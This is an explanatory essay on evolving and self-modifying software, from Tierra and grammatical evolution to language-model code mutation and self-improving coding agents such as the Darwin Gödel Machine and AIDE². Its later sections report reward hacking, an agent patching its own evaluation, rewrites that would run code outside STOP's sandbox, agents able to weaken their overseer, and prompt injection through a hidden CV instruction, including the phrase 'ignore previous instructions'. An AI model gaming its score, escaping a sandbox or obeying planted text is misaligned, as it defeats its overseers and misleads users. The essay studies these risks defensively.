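An automatic process that deletes one random character from the Java line `int total = price * 2;` cannot produce a new working program. Of the 22 possible deletions, four (`=`, `*`, `2` and `;`) leave text that does not parse. Another 14 create an unknown name, such as `pric`, or rename `total` so that later lines cannot find it. The remaining four remove optional spaces and do not affect what the program does.

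Useful changes also tend to need several edits that fit together, so Christen's program had almost no chance of declaring a variable and giving it a value, even though it picked whole words.

Editing whole statements usually produces code that parses, but the code often fails to compile or pass its tests. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023), Brownlee, Callan and colleagues made 1,000 random edits to JCodec, a Java video library, by copying, deleting, replacing or swapping statements. Of the 967 edits that altered the code, 869 parsed, 227 compiled and 91 passed all the tests.

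### Tierra's language

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990 to find out whether machine code could evolve as living things do. According to Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), Tierra's programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and for space in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. They run on a virtual computer, a program that imitates a processor. No real processor uses Tierra's machine code, so the virtual computer also serves as a sandbox.

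Tierra has 32 instructions, each encoded in five bits. Five bits have exactly 32 values, so flipping any bit turns one legal instruction into another. Ray (1995) describes two unusual features of the language: a very small instruction set without numeric operands, and addressing by pattern. Because instructions carry no numbers, a program has to build any number it needs. To get 4, it sets a register to zero, flips the lowest bit to make 1, and shifts left twice.

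Ordinary machine code might contain "jump to address 12". If a mutation inserts an instruction at address 5, everything after it moves by one place, and the jump lands one instruction too early. Tierra instead marks places with two instructions that do nothing else, written as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 makes the virtual computer search nearby memory for the opposite pattern, 1110, and continue from there. The pattern moves with the code around it, so the jump still works after an insertion. If the search fails, the computer sets an error flag and ignores the jump.

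Tierra also restricts each program to writing in its own block of memory and the block it has reserved for its offspring, though the program may read and execute code anywhere. In Core World, an earlier system without such protection, programs soon began copying code into one another, until none could reproduce properly.

Ray started Tierra with one program of 80 instructions. Mutations came from random bit flips and copying errors. When memory filled up, the system removed old programs, and it removed those that caused errors sooner. Before long, parasites of 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the code for copying, but their jumps found the matching pattern in a neighbour, so they ran the neighbour's copying code. This didn't break the limit on writing, because they executed their neighbours' code without changing it.

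Programs that resisted the parasites then spread. Some of them captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, and others evolved to exploit those groups. Evolution also made copying more efficient. One program reproduced with just 22 instructions, and others copied two or three instructions instead of one in each pass through a loop, a technique programmers call loop unrolling.

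Legal instructions alone do not ensure such results. When Ray compared four instruction sets that moved data between registers in different ways, evolution followed strikingly different patterns. Taylor built a related system called Cosmos and concluded in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999) that such models had serious theoretical weaknesses, including a fixed structure for organisms and too few ways for them to interact. Tierra's approach also can't improve existing software until someone translates that software into a language like Tierra's.

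### Grammars and types

Another remedy is to keep a more familiar language but restrict the changes. In strongly typed genetic programming, a program is a tree of operations, each with declared types for its inputs and result. The comparison `price > 100` gives true or false, so it may replace another condition but not a number. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) applies such rules to edits that replace, insert or delete parts of the tree. For example, when an edit inserts an operation above an existing part, that part becomes one of the operation's inputs, so its result must have the type that input requires.

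Grammatical evolution stores a program as a list of numbers that choose between rules of a grammar. A tiny grammar for prices could be:

```
expression:  (0) expression operator expression   (1) price   (2) 2
operator:    (0) +   (1) *
```

The list 6, 4, 3, 8 produces the program `price * 2`. At each step, we divide the next number by the number of available choices, and the remainder selects one. There are three rules for an expression, so 6 leaves a remainder of 0, which selects "expression operator expression". For the first expression, 4 divided by 3 leaves 1, which gives `price`. There are two operators, so 3 leaves 1, which gives `*`. For the second expression, 8 divided by 3 leaves 2, which gives `2`.

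Changing the 3 to a 4 gives `price + 2`, and changing it to a 5 has no effect. Changing the 6 to a 7 reduces the entire program to `price`, because the remaining numbers go unused. Every finished program follows the grammar, but a small change to the list can have a large effect. If the list runs out before the program is complete, the system rereads the list from the start or discards it.

These methods ensure that code parses and, if the rules cover types, that its types agree, but they don't prevent crashes. Many systems define the result of dividing by zero as 1, which keeps a program running but can hide a mistake. The search also can't use anything the designer left out, as with a template.

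### Push programs and their offspring

Push, a language that Lee Spector designed for evolving programs, has types but does not need mutations to respect them. It keeps a separate stack for each type, such as whole numbers, true-or-false values and code. An instruction takes its inputs from the appropriate stacks, and if an input is missing, it does nothing. Take this program:

```
2 INTEGER.+ 3 INTEGER.*
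```

The 2 goes onto the integer stack. The addition needs two integers, but the stack holds only one, so nothing happens. The 3 then goes onto the stack, and the multiplication gives 6. If a mutation deletes the 2, neither instruction has enough inputs, and the program ends with 3 on the stack. The program doesn't crash in either case. A limit on the number of steps stops endless loops.

Because code is one of the types, a Push program can also build other programs. In most genetic programming, a fixed procedure mutates programs from outside. In autoconstructive evolution, programs produce their own offspring. A simple version works like this:

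1. The system puts a copy of the program on the program's own code stack.
2. It runs the program, whose instructions may rearrange, remove or add pieces of that copy.
3. It takes whatever is on top of the code stack at the end as the child.

`CODE.CDR` removes the first item from a list of code, so a program that uses it once may produce a child without the parent's first instruction. The instructions that the child uses to make its own children may also differ from the parent's, so the method of variation evolves along with the programs. Some systems reject exact copies because a population of perfect copiers would stop changing. The programs can't control how parents are selected or the limits on running time and program size.

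Faults are harder to notice in Push because it gives no warning when it ignores an instruction. A program may skip a calculation and still return a plausible number.

### Programs that rewrite one another

Hickinbotham, Stepney and colleagues point out in *Embodied genomes and metaprogramming* that nothing in physics corresponds to a program crash. When two molecules meet, whatever happens is legal. They describe two ways to give software the same property. A designer can make every interaction legal, which is fairly simple in a language close to machine code, or have the virtual machine catch errors and isolate the program responsible. They expect self-modifying programs in high-level languages to need error catching.

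The Stringmol system uses a language in which every interaction is legal. Its programs are strings of characters modelled on RNA, a molecule that can both store information and drive chemical reactions. Letters form patterns, and a few other symbols act as instructions. Two strings bind where their patterns roughly match. One then runs as code and can copy or change the other, which serves as data. A string can switch roles the next time it binds, so Stringmol has no permanent boundary between code and data.

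Tierra's limit on writing protects each program from its neighbours, whereas Stringmol lets a program change any string it binds to. The code that copies strings is itself a string, so an inaccurate copier can produce a new copier that works differently. Hickinbotham and colleagues warn that a completely unconstrained system could modify itself out of existence. They recommend limiting the supply of energy to prevent unlimited copying, and suggest that limiting the lifetime of strings can also help. Strings that expire must keep renewing themselves, but the system then needs several copies of anything important.

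In the artificial cells described earlier, self-modification stays within one genotype, where some genes change others. Every gene is an instruction, so the cell can still carry out a gene that has been changed. In tests, researchers also reused an evolved genotype to grow or copy structures other than the one it had evolved to produce.

### How many random changes software survives

Ordinary software often still passes its tests after a random change, though nobody designed it to. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested 22 programs: 14 from everyday use, four from software-testing research and four that sort lists. They copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code, or instructions in the assembly code. They changed only code that the tests executed, because changes elsewhere would have passed automatically. For each program and each kind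 of change, they made at least 200 variants, counting variants that compiled to the same code as one. An average of 36.8% passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

Weak tests explain part of this result. The everyday programs' tests executed only about 38% of their statements, and 43.7% of variants passed. But the sorting programs' tests covered all their code, and 26.7% of their variants still passed. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 surviving variants of one sorting program, bubble sort, and found that all sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables without affecting the answer, and six did unnecessary extra work.

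Another test for bubble sort required only that the program compile and run without crashing. Of the variants, 84.8% passed this test, but only about a quarter passed the tests that checked the output. Most changes therefore left a program that ran but no longer sorted correctly.

If each change had a 36.8% chance of being harmless and the changes acted independently, a program would still work after five of them less than 1% of the time. Testing after every change allows a longer series. Schulte and colleagues started with a sorting program of fewer than 200 assembly instructions, kept only variants that passed the tests, and eventually reached working programs 250 changes away from the original.

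Some surviving changes were useful. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed the existing tests. They then ran tests for the planted bugs, and the search had not used these tests. Of the 55 bugs, 12 were each fixed in at least one variant.

Every copied or moved statement in these results came from a working program, so it was already grammatical. The results therefore do not show that source code tolerates random typing errors. The figure also depends on the language and the kind of change. Only 9% of Brownlee and colleagues' statement edits in Java passed. A change that passes the tests may still be unsafe, as with GenProg's deletions.

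### Language models as a source of changes

A language model trained on code learns which edits programmers tend to make together. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) showed the advantage of this with a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by 2. The researchers introduced up to five bugs, first by misnaming the four variables one at a time and then by changing the 2 to a 3. They compared random mutation with a small model trained on changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each had to repair all the bugs in a single step. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as bugs were added, and none of its 100,000 attempts repaired all five. The model repaired all five in some attempts.

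The model received the message "Fixed bugs" and a comment explaining what the function should return, neither of which random mutation could use. But the experiment showed that a model can make several matching changes at once.

Brownlee and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to edit JCodec. When the prompt specified the language, the project and the format of the answer, 331 of 645 edits compiled and 292 passed the tests. A prompt that only asked for alternative code produced no edits that their software could parse.

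Code from later models compiles more often, though results vary with the task. *irace-evo* (2025) reported that 13% of model-written C++ variants failed to compile in one run and 20% in another. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) found that about 60% of candidates passed both Python's compiler and a short trial run. Its system therefore requests 12 candidates when it needs 10, and fills any gaps with older ones.

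Two studies of larger collections of model-written programs distinguish programs that compile from programs that work. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write 9,632 control programs for industrial machines. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,779 programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for one difficult contest problem.

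| Source of the code | Compiled | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random statement edits to JCodec (Brownlee and colleagues) | 23% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 edits to JCodec (Brownlee and colleagues) | 51% | 45% |
| Industrial control programs (Chen and colleagues) | 84% | 72% |
| Programs for one contest problem (Xu and colleagues) | 95% | 15% |

The table can't measure progress because the tasks differ too much, and its last two rows include programs written from scratch. But the table does show that most failures in the contest programs came after compilation. Of all the contest programs, 21.0% crashed on every test, 52.5% gave wrong answers on every test, and 3.8% took too long on every test. The contest problem was unusually hard, and some searches never found a working program for it.

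The gap between code that compiles and code that works is wider for longer programs. When models wrote control programs directly from a description, the share that compiled exceeded the share that worked by 3.7 percentage points if the reference solution had at most 20 lines, and by 24.1 points if it had more than 80. One program was meant to shift four stored bits along by one place, but it updated the first bit before copying it to the second, so the new value spread through all four. The program compiled and its final output was right, but its output at two earlier steps was wrong.

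Error messages let a model repair a failed candidate instead of starting again. Xu and colleagues found that when a program passed only some tests, the model's next version passed all of them 52% of the time with detailed results and error messages, compared with 36% with only the number of tests passed and a total score. Chen and colleagues raised the share of working programs from 74.6% to 83.3% by combining compiler feedback with a choice among several candidates.

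A change can also pass because it does nothing, and a search that tests many such changes wastes much of its effort. In *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement*, Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,232 model-written patches with an automatic classifier, which labelled 2,711 of them "No change". The count is rough because the classifier was only about 66% accurate overall.

### Whether models narrow the search

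Brownlee and colleagues' results look less favourable to GPT-3.5 once duplicates are removed. With the more detailed prompt described above, it produced 292 passing edits, but only 154 were distinct. Random insertions of commands such as `break` and `return` produced 161 distinct ones. In a separate search for faster code, random statement edits also produced the largest improvement, saving 508 milliseconds compared with 395 for the model's best edit.

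Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, examined repetition directly by asking a model to change a small program that steers an agent around a grid, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid change and used no evaluator, so any narrowing came from the way the model made changes. When comparing the programs' structures, they ignored details such as which way the agent turns.

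Across 150 series with 50 different prompts, the median series contained about 10 structures, while random mutation in the same language produced about 143. One series alternated between two programs for most of its 300 steps.

The number of structures produced depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and also on the model. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 structures, about as many as random mutation, while asking for "a small mutation" produced fewer than two. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one structure in some series, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. However, the researchers ran each combination of model and prompt only once, and they used a programming language far smaller than Python or Java. Programs with the same structure can also behave differently.

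Language models can produce more varied changes than other methods. In mutation testing, researchers insert faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) found that faults from the best model-based methods introduced 49 new types of syntax element, more than those from any other method compared. That figure covers separate changes to many pieces of code, so a model could still return to earlier versions when it changes the same program repeatedly.

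*TurboEvolve* (2026) suggests that some of the repetition occurs because each request omits what the model proposed in the others, so separate requests can return near-duplicates. It proposes asking for several distinct candidates in a single response. Xu and colleagues instead restarted stalled searches with a prompt for a substantially different algorithm. The next program used a different family of algorithms 86% of the time, compared with 66% when the model continued from the best program so far, but the restarts did not measurably improve the final scores.

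## AI agents that rewrite their own source code

A coding agent can edit the code of its own harness, including the tools and instructions it will use for its next edit. If an edit makes it a better programmer, its later edits may improve too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers already use agents extensively in research and engineering. Several groups have now used such agents to edit the agents' own code. Each group then needs an acceptance check to decide which new versions of the agent to keep.

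### The Gödel machine

The strictest check is a mathematical proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with a problem solver, which acts on the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements. It also holds axioms, statements that it takes as true, about its hardware, its own starting code, its environment and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

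*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and E means the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The proof searcher generates replacement programs along with proofs about them. It runs a replacement only after proving this statement:

*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep the current program and continue searching)

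The right-hand side accounts for every better replacement the machine might find later. Suppose the current program would earn 100 if it never changed, a proposed rewrite would earn 110, and further searching is expected to lead to 130 after accounting for the resources the search uses. The machine must reject the rewrite because continuing to search is worth more. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite that passes is the best choice available, provided the axioms are consistent.

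A rewrite may replace almost any part of the agent, including the problem solver, the proof searcher and the check itself, but not parts that the hardware controls, such as the clock. The check is protected because a rewrite that weakens it must first pass the existing version.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has been impractical, partly because of the limits of proof. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to ignore even a very useful improvement if it cannot prove that the change is useful.

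Many ordinary improvements are very hard to prove beneficial. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a brief interruption, but it is much harder to prove that a language-model agent will benefit from a tool for running tests. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the benefit depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof would require axioms from which to derive how a large language model will respond to a new tool, and nobody has such axioms.

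Finding a proof can also take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries small programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the computing time that shrinks as the program gets longer. If the programming language has 32 instructions and the right program is ten instructions long, its share is 1 in 32<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. If that program needs 1,000 steps, a computer performing a billion steps per second will take about 36 years to finish it. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but it needs a proof for that as well.

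### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine began with one simple coding agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or replace whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and adds to it in a repeated cycle:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that solve many tasks and have few working "children".
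2. **Propose a change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and a record of a task that it failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request that a programmer might receive.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Score the result.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
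5. **Store the agent.** The system keeps every new agent that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

These numbers of tasks apply to SWE-bench Verified. For the first step, the system gives each agent this weight, where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is its number of working children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

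An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. With three agents in the archive, the chances could be:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

Agent A solves the most tasks, but the system will probably choose B because it has not yet tried to improve B. Agent C is weak but still has a small chance of being chosen, because it may contain an idea that becomes useful later.

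The acceptance check is much more lenient than the Gödel machine's. It requires only that a new agent still work as a coding agent, and about 51% passed. An agent's benchmark score influences how often the system chooses it as a parent, but a low score does not remove it from the archive.

### What the agent could change

The agent could edit its own Python code, which contained its prompts, its tools and its workflow, meaning the steps it follows to solve a task. These parts stayed fixed:

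- the weights of the language models, which are the numbers they learn in training;
- the benchmark's tasks and tests;
- the archive and the procedure for choosing parents;
- the sandbox and its time limits.

The model that proposed changes was also outside the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could rewrite the selection procedure or train new models, and a later system, Hyperagents, lets an agent rewrite the procedure that generates improvements. The researchers also monitored the changes using the archive, which recorded which agent each new agent came from.

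The model that proposed changes had access to the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues examined the logs and the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### How much the agent improved

After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is probably the better estimate of the improvement, because the search selected the best agent by its score on the 50 tasks.

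The changes resembled those a human engineer might make. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace text without rewriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best one.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
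| No self-modification: the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The system gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench with self-modification and 19 without it, so most of the improvement did not require the editing agent to get better at editing. Self-modification added the other 11 points, a substantial gain but far from runaway progress.

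Removing the archive did more damage. Without it, each new agent replaced the last, so a bad edit made every later improvement harder. The archive also allowed agents that scored worse than their parents to produce better descendants. In the full SWE-bench run, scores fell twice along the line that led to the winning agent, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that discarded every agent worse than its parent would have ended that line.

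The full system's lead on Polyglot is unlikely to be luck alone, since its three runs there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the full system may have done better partly because its agents used more computing time on each task. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each.

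The improved code also helped other models, though unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, with the same model, the original agent scored 35.6% and the improved one 36.8%. Much of what the search found on Polyglot apparently suited only the model used in that search.

### Earlier and later designs

Two systems from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short "improver", a program that asks GPT-4 for better versions of another program and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. The system scored each new improver by averaging the scores of the solutions it produced on a set of tasks. An improver developed on one task also worked on others. On 3-SAT,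 a type of logic puzzle, its solutions scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for those of the original improver. With the weaker GPT-3.5, repeated self-improvement usually made the results worse.

STOP always applied the improver in the same way. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction. Its agent can read and replace functions in its own running Python process, including those that decide what to change. An earlier example used the same technique to replace the shop's scoring function in two lines. After each round the agent tests itself and decides whether to continue. It scored 64.2% on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 53.4% for a method that kept the improvement procedure fixed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the two were almost equal, at 34.9% and 34.6%.

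In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) had a full coding agent rewrite its own code. The best version so far examines the results of earlier versions and writes the next one. In 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the agent built better editing tools and a way to find where a program defines a name. Its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%, though it fell from 44% to 27% at iteration 13 before reaching 53% at iteration 14. The approach did little to improve results on mathematics and science questions, which the underlying model already answered well without the agent's extra steps.

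Two more recent systems build on the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) changes how the search chooses parents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expands the evidence used to make each edit. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt, but this one can also show two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, or attempts by two agents at the same task.

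Comparing attempts helps to locate a fault. Suppose one task requires an agent to search, edit and test, and another requires it to search, plan and review. If a single fault causes the agent to fail both, the fault must be in its searching. Either failure alone could have come from any of three steps. The full Mendel system, which compares both tasks and agents, scored 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks. It scored 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between agents.

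AIDE², a system by Srikanth and colleagues, improves an agent that does AI research, such as training models and designing algorithms. One agent rewrites another's code, and the system keeps the new version only if it has a higher average score on private test data. In eight days, the system produced 99 proposals and accepted seven.

The table compares these designs. Its entry for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's sandbox comes from SourcePulse's summary of the agent's code, *self_improving_coding_agent by MaximeRobeyns*, which describes isolation with Docker, a tool for running programs in separate containers.

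| System | Permitted region | Acceptance check | Sandbox or other separation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023, history) | The improver program | Highest average task score among the versions tried | A sandbox that the editable program could choose not to use | 3-SAT: 75.1%, against 21.2% for the original improver |
| Gödel Agent (2024, history) | All the agent's code, including the part that makes changes | The agent judges its own test results | Changes take effect in the agent's own process | MGSM: 64.2%, against 53.4% with a fixed improvement procedure |
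| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | The agent's whole codebase | The best version by score, cost and time writes the next one | Docker container | SWE-bench, 50 tasks: 17% to 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's Python code | The new agent compiles and can still edit code | Sandbox with time limits | SWE-bench: 20.0% to 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026), in tests by Liu and colleagues | The agent's code | Task results guide which agents the search develops | Containers without network access | SWE-bench, 60 tasks: 68.3% to 73.3% |
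| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | The agent's code | Task results guide which agents the search develops | Containers without network access; host files are read-only | SWE-bench, 60 tasks: 68.3% to 78.3% |
| AIDE² (2026) | The research agent's code | Higher average score on private data than the best version so far | Private data hidden from the agent; fixed budget for each task | Average score: 0.703 to 0.778 |

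The results cannot be used to rank the methods, because the underlying models differ. The Mendel system's starting agent used the newer model Qwen3.6 and solved 68.3% of its tasks before any rewriting, more than the Darwin system's best agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the Huxley system's original result as 56.7%, while Liu and colleagues obtained 73.3% with Qwen3.6.

Liu and colleagues compared the Huxley and Mendel systems using the same model and number of tests. The two differed by five percentage points on SWE-bench, which is only three tasks out of 60. Their tests on new benchmarks are more persuasive. They took the agents that had developed on Polyglot and tried them on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. The starting agent had solved 16.7%, the Mendel agent solved 26.7%, and the Huxley agent solved 13.3%, so rewriting had slightly reduced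 the Huxley agent's ability on these problems.

Agents can also improve when they may change less of their own code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists an agent that raises its score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4% by creating new tools while it works.

### Do better coders improve themselves better?

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at improving its own code, since self-improvement is also a coding task. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score on coding tasks often does not match its ability to improve itself. An agent may score well because of a change that leaves little room for further improvement, while a lower-scoring agent may have code that is easier to extend.

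The Huxley system judges a potential parent by its descendants' results as well as its own. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 200 of 500, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its descendants solve 300 of 500. Agent A scores better individually, but B and its descendants have together solved 324 of 560 tasks, compared with 230 of 560 for A and its descendants. The system will usually choose B as the parent, though the choice is partly random, especially when an agent and its descendants have attempted few tasks.

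Srikanth and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. In AIDE²'s main run, an agent that human engineers had developed over two years made all the edits, so the improved agents never edited themselves. The researchers later had one of the improved agents make the edits and compared it with the human-designed agent. Each made 50 rounds of edits in three separate runs, starting from the same code. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the human-designed one, but three runs are too few to show that this difference is real.

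This result matters for predictions that self-improvement will speed up. If improved agents are no better at making the next improvement, progress may continue at the same rate or slow down as the easy changes run out. The experiment did not show which is more likely, and further runs would have been too expensive. It also kept the underlying models fixed, so it did not test agents that help train better models.

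### When the score rises but the work does not improve

The main failure in these systems is reward hacking, in which a change raises the score without improving the work. Zelikman et al. and Srikanth et al. both report cases. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, because the search selects whatever scores well.

The formula that Robeyns and colleagues used to choose the best agent shows how a reasonable-looking score can select the wrong candidate. Half of the score depends on the share of tasks solved, a quarter on low cost and a quarter on speed:

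score = 0.5 × (share solved) + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

A task that costs $10 or more earns nothing for cost, and one that takes 300 seconds or more earns nothing for speed. If the agent runs out of time, the system also halves its score. Now compare a careful agent with one that gives up immediately:

| Candidate | Share solved | Cost per task | Time per task | Score |
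|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 50% | $6 | 240 seconds | 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40 |
| Agent that gives up | 0% | $0 | 0 seconds | 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The formula can score an agent that does nothing above one that does useful work. This did not happen in the reported run, where the agents were cheap and fast enough for useful work to score more than 0.5 overall, the score for doing nothing. But the margin was not always large. The starting agent solved 17% of its SWE-bench tasks. If SWE-bench were the only benchmark, the agent would have scored 0.43 at its average cost and time across all benchmarks, $1.91 and 130 seconds.

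A simple fix is to reward low cost and speed only on tasks the agent solves. The agent that gives up would then score 0, and the careful agent would score 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.325. This follows the same principle as Google Cloud's advice that speed should not compensate for a wrong answer.

Even with a well-designed score, a search can select the wrong agent by chance. Suppose a search produces 80 equally good agents, each with a 50% chance of solving any of 60 tasks. The luckiest will typically solve about 39 of them, or 65%. The search will treat that agent as a major improvement, although it would solve only about half of a new set of tasks. In AIDE², a lucky version becomes the code that all later rounds edit, so Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single such mistake can derail the search. They run each task several times to reduce the risk. The Darwin system tests its strongest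 agents on more tasks for the same reason, and its archive keeps the alternatives available.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

A separate evaluator prevents the agent from making its scoring formula worse, though it cannot correct a formula that is already bad. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its benchmark and selection procedure outside the code that the agent edits. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a weaker boundary, because the agent may edit its entire codebase, including the definitions of two of its four benchmarks. The codebase also contains the agent's overseer, a language model that checks on it about every 30 seconds and can stop it if it gets stuck or strays from its task. An edit meant to save time or money could weaken that oversight.

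Instructing a model to keep its code in a sandbox is a poor substitute for enforcing the sandbox. In STOP, the program that GPT-4 was rewriting could turn the sandbox on or off. Zelikman and colleagues asked for 10,000 rewrites, and a simple text check found that 0.42% would have run code outside the sandbox. When they added a warning, the rate was 0.46%, a difference small enough to be chance. Even at these low rates, a search that tries thousands of changes would produce dozens of such rewrites and might keep one if it scored well. If the whole program runs inside a sandbox and has no setting to turn it off, the protection does not depend on what the model writes.

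While a research agent works on a task, AIDE² shows it a public score that helps it choose its next step. The system then measures the finished solution on private data and uses only that result to decide whether to keep the agent. An agent that fits its solution too closely to the public data is therefore less likely to be kept. Each agent also has the same budget for a given task, so none can win by using more resources.

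This separation may have reduced reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on writing faster code for graphics chips, a kind of work that the search had not used. They put the code into a complete training program and counted a case as reward hacking if the speed-up disappeared. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. The experiment does not show which changes caused the fall.

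In one case, an AIDE² agent patched its own evaluation. The scoring program crashed whenever a single test failed, and the patch let the remaining tests continue. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the fault rather than exploiting it. But an agent that can repair its evaluation can probably also damage it. It would be safer for the agent to report the fault and leave the repair to a person or a separate program.

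People may also struggle to check a successful agent. Srikanth and colleagues describe their improved agents as complex and hard to interpret, with parts that may do nothing useful. For example, the final agent contains a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored high by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on the agent's later runs, they found that it had not changed any choices.

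## When text becomes instructions for an AI agent

An agent can change its later behaviour by writing text that its language model will read, without editing any code. Memory permissions can't control this, just as they can't control text that an interpreter runs, because the processor treats the text only as data.

The agent's harness joins all the model's input into one stream of tokens (words or parts of words). The stream may include the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's notes and a web page the agent has just opened. The model predicts the next token from the whole stream, so a sentence on the web page can influence the agent's next action much as a sentence from the user can. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter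 who asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate.

### How far the comparison with code holds

Prompt injection is a code-data transition in the broad sense. The system receives the CV as material to assess but follows part of it as an instruction. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, works similarly. A program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs any commands the text contains. Programmers prevent this by sending the text separately as a parameter, the same fix Christen's program needed. David C, who works at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix because they do not distinguish instructions from data internally.

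Unlike a page of memory, a sentence has no execute permission, and there is no identifiable moment when a model stops treating it as information and starts acting on it. Machine code also has an exact grammar, so Native Client could reject every function that contained a forbidden instruction. But ordinary language has many ways to word the same order, and a filter for "ignore previous instructions" would miss the others.

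A model may also follow a planted sentence in one run and ignore it in the next, or follow it only partly, for example by writing a more favourable summary. A document that caused no trouble in a hundred tests could therefore still cause trouble later.

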